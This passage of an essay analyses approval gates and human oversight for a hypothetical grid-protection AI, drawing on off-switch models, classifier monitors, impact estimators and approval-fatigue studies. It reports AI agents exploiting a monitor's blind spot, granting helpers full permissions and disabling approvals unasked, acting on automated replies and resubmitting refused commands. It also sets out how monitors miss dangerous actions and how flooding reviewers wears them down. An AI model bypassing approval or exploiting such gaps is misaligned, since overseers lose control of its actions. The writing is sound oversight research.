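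In the 60% case, asking the weak reviewer is worse than not asking. The AI can reject the blackout on its own estimate, which puts the plan's expected value at −20. But if it submits the plan anyway and treats her approval as permission, the blackout will usually go ahead. A protective AI should therefore drop any plan it expects to do more harm than good, and use approval as a second check. The gate is most valuable when the AI is in doubt, though a careless reviewer can also do the most damage then.

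Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error:

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic the reviewer is. When β is zero she is always right, and as it grows her decisions approach coin flips. At any positive β, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If β is 100, she approves 73% of the good blackouts and stops 88% of the bad ones. Asking her is still worth about 13.7 in the 80% case.

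This model's assumption is reasonable for a careful person who finds small differences hard to judge, but not for someone who has stopped reading the requests, because she will approve a disastrous plan as readily as a trivial one.

Mathematically, not asking is sometimes the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off-switch. That conclusion is sensible for the car, but the same reasoning is worrying in a protective AI, which has an incentive to go around its reviewers if it is sure of its goal and considers them incompetent.

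The model also covers a single decision in which the person's response is the robot's only source of information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. A robot's uncertainty about what people want therefore cannot fully replace an enforced gate.

### Choosing which questions to ask

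A gate applies to a plan the AI has already made. The AI can also ask beforehand what it may change, and then plan around the answers. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing these questions when the user will answer only a few.

In one example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot sorts the features of the building into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. A penalty on all side effects would discourage the robot from dirtying the carpet even if the user didn't mind, whereas asking lets the robot find out whether the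 user minds.

The method first discards questions whose answers can't affect the plan. To do this, it finds the best route under different combinations of permissions and notes which unknown features those routes would change. One of the boxes and one of the doors are not on any of these routes, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

The robot then uses minimax regret to choose a limited number of the remaining questions. Regret is the value lost compared with the best choice one could have made. The robot calculates the largest regret that each possible set of questions could lead to, and asks the set whose largest regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2009) had used this standard in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to find good plans when people can't state their preferences exactly.

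Suppose the grid AI can ask one question. It already has a permitted plan worth 20. A plan worth 70 would need permission to disconnect a steelworks, and a plan worth 50 would need permission to drain a reservoir. If the AI asks about the steelworks, the worst case is that the engineer refuses but would have allowed the reservoir plan. The AI then gets 20 when it could have had 50, a regret of 30. If it asks about the reservoir, the worst case is that the engineer refuses but would have allowed the steelworks plan. The AI then gets 20 when it could have had 70, a regret of 50. It should therefore ask about the steelworks, because the worst-case regret is smaller.

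Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated offices, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. In the cases they could also check by exhaustive search, the method found equally good questions in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was greatest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, addresses the case in which the robot has no plan known to be safe. The robot then tries to find one with as few questions as possible, or to prove that none exists.

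The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its world works and that the user answers correctly. These assumptions suit questions about preferences, such as whether the AI may disconnect a steelworks. An engineer can answer that, but she may know no more than the AI about whether the attack is real.

Current language-model agents are also poor at choosing which questions to ask. Tang and colleagues tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks and used optimization software to determine which hidden facts would change the best plan. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the facts that made no difference. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts at the start.

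### Training a model to replace the reviewer

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to reduce the work of reviewing by training a second model to do it. They defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games, such as letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a learning agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the move, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the person permanently.

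The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it was no longer penalised, so it forgot why it should stay away and eventually went back. Blocking doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so the comparison favours a gate over a learned penalty, although this penalty was for specific catastrophes and not for impact in general.

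In Road Runner, agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of an easy level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could still die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent found this gap by trial and error, with no plan to deceive anyone. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training examples, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

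The human labour needed to train a Blocker can be calculated with a simple formula:

Human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from, so the person had to watch for a little over four hours. A more careful agent attempts fewer catastrophes, so the person has to watch longer to collect the same number. If only one observation in 100,000 were a catastrophe, the same training would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year. A protective AI might propose a regional blackout once in several years, which is far too rarely for a model to learn from an engineer's decisions alone.

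Researchers are still working on automated intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) presents a system for training robots in which a learned agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop.

Saunders and colleagues suggested reducing the labour by involving the person only when the agent approaches danger or something unfamiliar. In some environments the person wouldn't have to watch, because the software could hold a suspicious action until someone had time to judge it. This is essentially an approval gate, and they said it would prevent every catastrophe only if whatever decides when to call the person never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe.

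## Who estimates the impact before a person is asked?

An approval gate seems to have the same problem that makes impact penalties hard to design, because somebody still has to express an action's effect on the world as a number. Suppose the engineer on duty at a power grid is asked to approve an AI's plan only if its estimated impact is above 30. If the AI plans to seize every company's control systems, the impact estimator might give the plan a score of 10 because no lights would go out. The gate would then send the commands on without asking the engineer, and she would find out afterwards.

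That number combines things that vary separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how AI agents handle risk, rates an action on several dimensions, including the severity of its direct harm, how many people or systems it affects, how much else depends on them, and how permanent the result is. A blackout affects two million people but ends after six hours. The seizure might affect only a few dozen computers, but the whole country depends on them and the operators may be unable to take them back. An estimator that mainly counted affected people would send the blackout to a person for approval but let the seizure proceed without it.

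### Why a threshold can tolerate some errors

A gate needs less precise impact estimates than a penalty does. Under a penalty, a small error in one plan's estimated impact can change which plan the AI chooses. In the earlier table of grid actions, with a penalty weight of 1.48, rating the blackout's impact at 38 instead of 40 would switch the AI's choice from the seizure to the blackout. The gate only uses the estimate to decide which side of 30 an action falls on, so it holds the blackout whether the estimate is 35 or 400.

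Designers can also send doubtful cases to a person. If they know the estimator is never wrong by more than a factor of three, they can lower the threshold to 10 and catch every action whose true impact is above 30. The engineer will then have to approve some actions whose true impact is only 4.

This works for errors of degree, but misrating the seizure is a different kind of error. An estimator that ignores control will rate the seizure at 10 with full confidence, so nothing will mark the case as doubtful. A rough measure of impact is enough for a gate, but it still has to include the relevant factors, such as control.

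The estimates also tend to be too low, because both methods reward underestimation. Under a penalty with a weight of 1, each unit the AI takes off the estimate adds a unit to the plan's score, whether or not the real effect gets smaller. Under a gate, cutting the estimate from 80 to 40 gains nothing, but cutting it from 31 to 29 avoids a delay and a possible refusal. Suppose the AI values an immediate blackout at 100, waiting reduces that to 95, and the engineer refuses one request in ten. Asking is then worth 85.5 to the AI, so it gains 14.5 by getting under the threshold.

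The AI can lower the estimate honestly by planning a smaller blackout, which is what the designers want. It can also describe the same blackout in milder terms or choose a method that the estimator is bad at rating. It can do this without intending to deceive, because training that rewards finished tasks will strengthen any habit that reduces interruptions.

### The acting AI

The AI that proposes the action has the most information about it, including the plan, the evidence and the alternatives it rejected. It also gains the most from a low estimate. Even without a motive to underestimate, current models can estimate impact poorly, because they may recognise a danger when asked about it but hardly take it into account when they act.

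Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether company policy permits a particular upload. They gave both versions to six language models. In one test, the model had to allow or block the action. In another, it chose its own next step. Chen and colleagues then measured how much the safety fact changed each response:

Effect on judgment = P(block, if unsafe) − P(block, if safe)

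Effect on action = P(act, if safe) − P(act, if unsafe)

The effect on action was smaller than the effect on judgment in all six models. It was 42.0 percentage points compared with 73.2 for a Qwen model, and 1.7 compared with 58.8 for GLM-4.7-Flash. As a judge, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions, but as an agent it took 98.3% of them. The six were not the most capable models of their time, so the size of the gap may be different in stronger ones.

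Designers can partly remedy this by making the impact estimate a separate step, even if the same model produces it. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues presented the choice as a checkpoint, meaning a separate decision about one action with no follow-up. The safety fact then mattered more in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar gap in how often models ask. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about everyday work such as editing files, sending messages and buying things. In each, a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models first judged a proposed action, then carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. Pochampally cautions that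 the cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. The tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission.

The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally tested three of them on cases where a stated policy determined whether to ask, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on "act" and "ask" cases) was between 97.3% and 100%. An instruction to ask before disconnecting more than 10,000 homes should therefore work better than one to ask before doing anything drastic.

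The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it. OpenAI considers this figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for named critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often AI models caused bad outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, in deliberately ambiguous office tasks. A written policy on when to ask reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Astra had fewer failures to prevent, and its rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra still failed in other tests. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked it to set up an hourly helper for fixing failed code checks. Without asking,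 Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions.

An AI may ask for permission and then act without a person's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. An enforced gate prevents this by blocking the action until the reviewer answers.

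### A separate model

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, is the best-documented example of a second model in this role. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, fixed rules let through actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project. All other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

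The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. The disadvantage of removing it is that if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

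Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

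The 17% therefore comes partly from misjudging whether the user consented, not from misjudging impact. A gate with an impact threshold doesn't need to guess what the user meant, because it can hold the overwrite for being large and let her say whether she wanted it. It will also hold many large actions that she clearly requested.

A separate model that estimates impact gains nothing when the task gets done, unless its designers train it on complaints about interruptions. But its mistakes can still favour the acting AI, which may find them by trial and error, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker. OpenAI tested what its models do after a similar reviewing model refuses a command. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. Sol usually submitted something similar, and each resubmission gives an estimator another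 chance to make a mistake.

More information can improve such a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic had never had access to. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

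### Rules, simulations and experts

Fixed rules can't be biased by a stake in the result or by an AI's arguments. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental web agent from Microsoft Research that uses rules as a first filter. The developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, while scrolling never is and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since one button plays a video and another buys a car, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

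Rules can also cover a kind of power that a count of affected people would miss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action, from those with no side effects to those that extend what the agent can do, such as creating sub-agents or giving credentials to another agent. A grid operator could add a similar class for actions that change who controls the equipment and hold them for approval. The engineer would then be asked about the seizure even if its estimated impact were 10.

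But a simple rule can often agree with people while missing details that matter. After seeing the DelegationBench scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule based on risky-sounding words. It agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of these pairs (19%), compared with 45.8% to 70.8% for the models.

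Simulation can reveal effects that nobody wrote a rule for. Before the gate sends the AI's commands to the real breakers, it could run them on a software model of the grid, which might show that they would overload a line in the next region. The simulator has no incentive to underestimate the impact, but its estimate will be wrong if the AI supplies mistaken or biased assumptions about the attack.

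Simulations are also most reliable where records are plentiful. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks, using a language model to imitate the software tools' responses. When another model compared a real record with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. No comparable collection of records exists for cyberattacks that spread across a national grid.

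Outside experts may know things that no database contains, such as which hospital has a broken generator. An independent expert gains little from a low estimate, but one who works for the operator may underestimate the impact to reduce interruptions or exaggerate it to avoid blame. Experts are too slow to rate every action, so they are more useful for classifying types of action in advance.

Human estimates also vary. Three computer-science students independently labelled the DelegationBench scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.543 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 for which of the four responses was right. The students were neither experts nor a representative group, and the scenarios were deliberately close calls.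 But the questions were about everyday matters such as thumbnails and calendars, and people may disagree more about whether six hours without power is worse than handing control to a machine.

That disagreement affects the other estimators too, since people supply the labels for training and testing them. Mozannar and colleagues note a related difficulty, which is that there is no ground truth for when an agent should interrupt its user for help, so they chose their instructions by informally trying out the system.

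### From error rates to requests

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when large actions are rare. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them above the impact threshold, and the estimator has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode. It correctly flags 83% of the 10 large actions, or about 8, and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. The reviewer gets about 48 requests, most of them false alarms, and about 2 large actions go ahead without review.

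Anthropic also reports error rates for the fast first stage alone, which show the downside of sending more doubtful cases to a person.

| Estimator | False alarms | Misses | Requests to the reviewer | Requests that matter | Large actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 48 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 858 | 9.3 | 0.7 |

The reviewer would have to read about 810 more requests to get the chance to stop one more large action. Lowering the threshold as a precaution is therefore practical only if the estimator already separates large actions from small ones well.

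The proportion of useful requests also falls as large actions become rarer. If only 1 of the 10,000 actions is above the threshold, the two-stage check produces about 41 requests, and there is a 17% chance that none of them is for that action.

These figures use rates from a classifier that looks for actions that exceed the user's instructions, which isn't the same as high impact. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Claude Code also doesn't send each blocked action to a person. The agent gets the refusal and looks for a safer method, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This saves the user's time, but a protective AI working this way could attempt a blackout several times before any engineer heard of it.

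### Small steps that add up

An estimator can rate every action correctly and still miss a large effect. If the AI isolates eight substations in an hour, each with an impact of 5, the total impact is 40. That is the same as the regional blackout, but the engineer hasn't received any requests. An impact penalty avoids this gap if it applies to every step.

Several agents can together move data somewhere it shouldn't be, even if none of them is malicious or planned it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes how one agent may read data from a sensitive source and a later one may write related information into a different application. Each action looks reasonable on its own, so an estimator that checks the agents separately can't detect the problem.

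Risk accumulates in a similar way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of at least one harmful action in a run of T steps, when each step has a probability h of being harmful:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.1%, the probability is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. h is constant in the formula, but harmful actions are too rare for a stable estimate of it, and attackers try to make past estimates useless.

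An agent can keep its average rate of harmful actions low and still do harm in many of its runs. Suppose an agent works in runs of 20 actions, and 40% of the runs include one harmful action. Only 5% of the actions in each of those runs are harmful, so the agent meets a limit of 5% harmful actions per run. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, found this pattern when they replayed recordings of agents doing office tasks, in which some documents contained hidden malicious instructions. A gate that they had tuned to limit the rate of harmful actions met its target, but in three of the four settings they reported, about as many runs ended in harm as with no gate.

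Their alternative is a cumulative budget. A ledger covers everything the agent has done in the current run and records any harm, such as private data leaving the organization. To decide how strict the gate should be, the designers replay n past runs and count those in which harm would have occurred before the gate stopped the agent. They then choose the loosest setting that satisfies:

(1 + harmful runs) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ budget

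With 492 past runs and a budget of 5%, the gate may let through at most 23 harmful runs. On average, the probability of harm in a new run is then at most 5%, if the new run is statistically like the old ones. In the replays, every gate tuned this way kept average harm within its budget. The strictest settings did this by stopping almost every run, especially with one of the two models that Yu and colleagues tested.

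A grid operator could apply the same idea to impact. The AI might have a daily impact budget of 30, with each isolated substation using 5, so that the seventh needs the engineer's approval. The operator has to decide whether reconnecting a substation restores the budget. In Yu and colleagues' ledger, harm stays on record even if the agent later repairs it. That prevents an agent from repeatedly causing harm and cleaning it up, but it would also mean that after a morning of false alarms, the grid AI could isolate fewer substations without approval.

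Adding up separate estimates can also give the wrong total. Two power lines might serve the same city, each as a backup for the other. Disconnecting either has almost no effect, but disconnecting both cuts off the city. The estimator therefore has to compare the current grid with the grid before the AI began to intervene. A stepwise baseline is unsuitable because it resets with each action, so it already includes a change the AI made ten minutes ago.

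### Actions without a precedent

People learn to trust an estimator by comparing its predictions with what happened, but for the actions that matter most in a protective AI, there may be nothing to compare. In the formula that Yu and colleagues use, the left side equals 1 ÷ (n + 1) even if none of the n past runs was harmful, so a budget of 1% requires at least 99 past runs and a budget of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999. A country that has never blacked out a region to stop a cyberattack has no past runs of that action, and it can't use records of routine rerouting instead, because the guarantee requires new cases to resemble old ones.

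The first blackout wouldn't show whether the estimate was right either, because nobody can observe what the attack would have done without it. Engineers can count the hours without power, but they have to estimate the damage the blackout prevented, perhaps with the same model that recommended it. If the engineer refuses the plan, she never learns what the blackout would have done.

The safest response is to require an AI to ask before doing anything novel, whatever the estimated impact. Yudkowsky's early requirement that an AI consult its user before developing new technology works this way. A protective AI should need to make few extra requests, since it will seldom propose something nobody has tried. The results with written policies also suggest that models could follow such a rule reliably when it clearly applies.

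A new plan can be hard to recognise because every command in it may be routine, as in a plan to open four hundred breakers. The test for novelty has to cover the whole plan and its combined effect, including who will be able to operate the grid afterwards. If the plan is new, the program should mark the estimate in the request as untested, so that the engineer doesn't mistake a figure of 40 for a measurement.

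## Do people still judge each request after many approvals?

Even when an approval gate pauses an action that needs review, it can fail because the person who receives the request may approve it without reading it. In a test of this that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

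The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue explains only part of this failure, because testers who had seen few prompts already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and fatigue may have had a smaller effect than the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% suggests.

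The fall still matters to anyone relying on human approval. In the earlier blackout example, where the attack has an 80% chance of being real, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 40. Asking one who approves every good plan and stops 17% of the bad ones is worth 6.8. If the reviewer stops only 5% of bad plans, asking is worth 2, and even a short delay could cancel that benefit.

### Approval in everyday use

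Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users' response to plans for whole tasks is more informative: they reject 39% of them, so they don't simply approve everything.

Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than trust.

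Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

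This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of those flagged sessions will contain serious harm even if auto mode is no safer.

### How far the result generalizes

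Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want people to stop approving each command. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The larger concern is that the testers were not protecting their own work, and people who are may behave differently.

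Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in August that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. But he had doubts about the automated check, which he pointed out still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

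No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In the most similar tests, people were more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, while those who saw one that spelled out the consequences refused about 76%.

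These tests don't contradict Anthropic's, because the conditions were much easier. Yan described every action in plain language, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Seven of Yan's 18 requests were worth refusing, as were half of those in the other study, while Anthropic's testers met a single bad request among many routine ones. After approving forty harmless requests, a person expects the next one to be harmless too, and so has less reason to read it than someone who has just refused two. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this expectation caused the gap, but they do suggest that the 13.6% result depends on the test conditions and is not a fixed limit on human attention.

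### When approval becomes a habit

Missing or uninformed approval contributes to some of the damage that agents do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without prompts.) They counted problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

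One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found faults in the model in 168 reports and in the surrounding software in 218, so faults in user review were the least common of the three causes. Their sample can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a public report when an approval prompt works.

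Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as letting the agent access the internet or read sensitive files. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

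Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

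But the agents may have improved, in which case it was reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the rise was clear for only one of the four agents they compared, GitHub Copilot. To separate fatigue from justified trust, researchers need to know which requests the reviewer should have refused. They know this in Anthropic's experiment because Anthropic planted those requests.

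### When asking more often makes things worse

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, a gate that asks about everything could let more danger through than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then declines:

reliability at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

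If C is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50 requests. Her chance of catching one falls to 80% by the 60th request and is 20% from the 90th onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to classify. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, while fixed rules handled the clear cases. Any action above a threshold went to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, but a low one sends the reviewer so many requests that she tires and approves dangerous actions. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through when the system sends everything to the reviewer and when it sends only the share of actions that works best.

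| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy is to send about 90 of the 125 actions for review and let the rest go ahead. This lets through 22% of the danger, compared with 39% if the reviewer sees all 125.

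This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The main result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer caught the same proportion of dangerous actions however many requests she had seen, sending her every request would be the safest policy. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real engineer can rest between shifts.

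An attacker could exploit this kind of curve by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A protective AI faces a similar danger, because someone planning to attack a power grid could first set off false alarms so that the engineer has already handled dozens of requests when the real one arrives.

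### Doctors and judges

Hospitals and courts have used forms of approval for much longer, with trained people making decisions that have serious consequences. In medicine, software issues warnings and the clinician decides, so the careless response is to dismiss the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

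Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who received more repeat reminders about the same patient. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time. Clinicians seem to have been reacting to the number of uninformative alerts rather than to long exposure.

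Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave similar reasons, including irrelevant and badly timed alerts. Low acceptance may still reflect good judgment, because clinicians often have information about the patient that the software lacks. Ancker and colleagues did not check which dismissals were mistakes.

Search warrants are a closer parallel to an approval gate. A police officer who wants to search a home writes an account of the evidence, and a judge approves or refuses the search before it happens. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications made through Utah's electronic system between 2017 and 2020. Judges approved over 93% of them on first submission and 98% eventually. The system records when a judge opens an application, so the researchers could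 time each review. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

These figures, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, don't by themselves prove that the judges were careless. A commentary on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, notes that nobody has established how many warrants judges should approve or how long a review should take. Police officers also learn what judges require and probably write their applications accordingly. But de Figueiredo and colleagues accounted for the documents' length and complexity, and concluded that judges had either not read many approved warrants carefully or not read them in full. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some where the review had clearly failed.

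The researchers don't blame poor judging. Utah's judges review warrants while on call, often late at night and alongside other urgent decisions such as bail. They are trained and independent, and a wrong decision can send armed officers into an innocent person's home. So training and high stakes don't guarantee careful review, which weakens the argument that a professional engineer would do much better than Anthropic's testers.

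### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. An AI that serves as a safety component in a country's electricity supply would probably count as high-risk.

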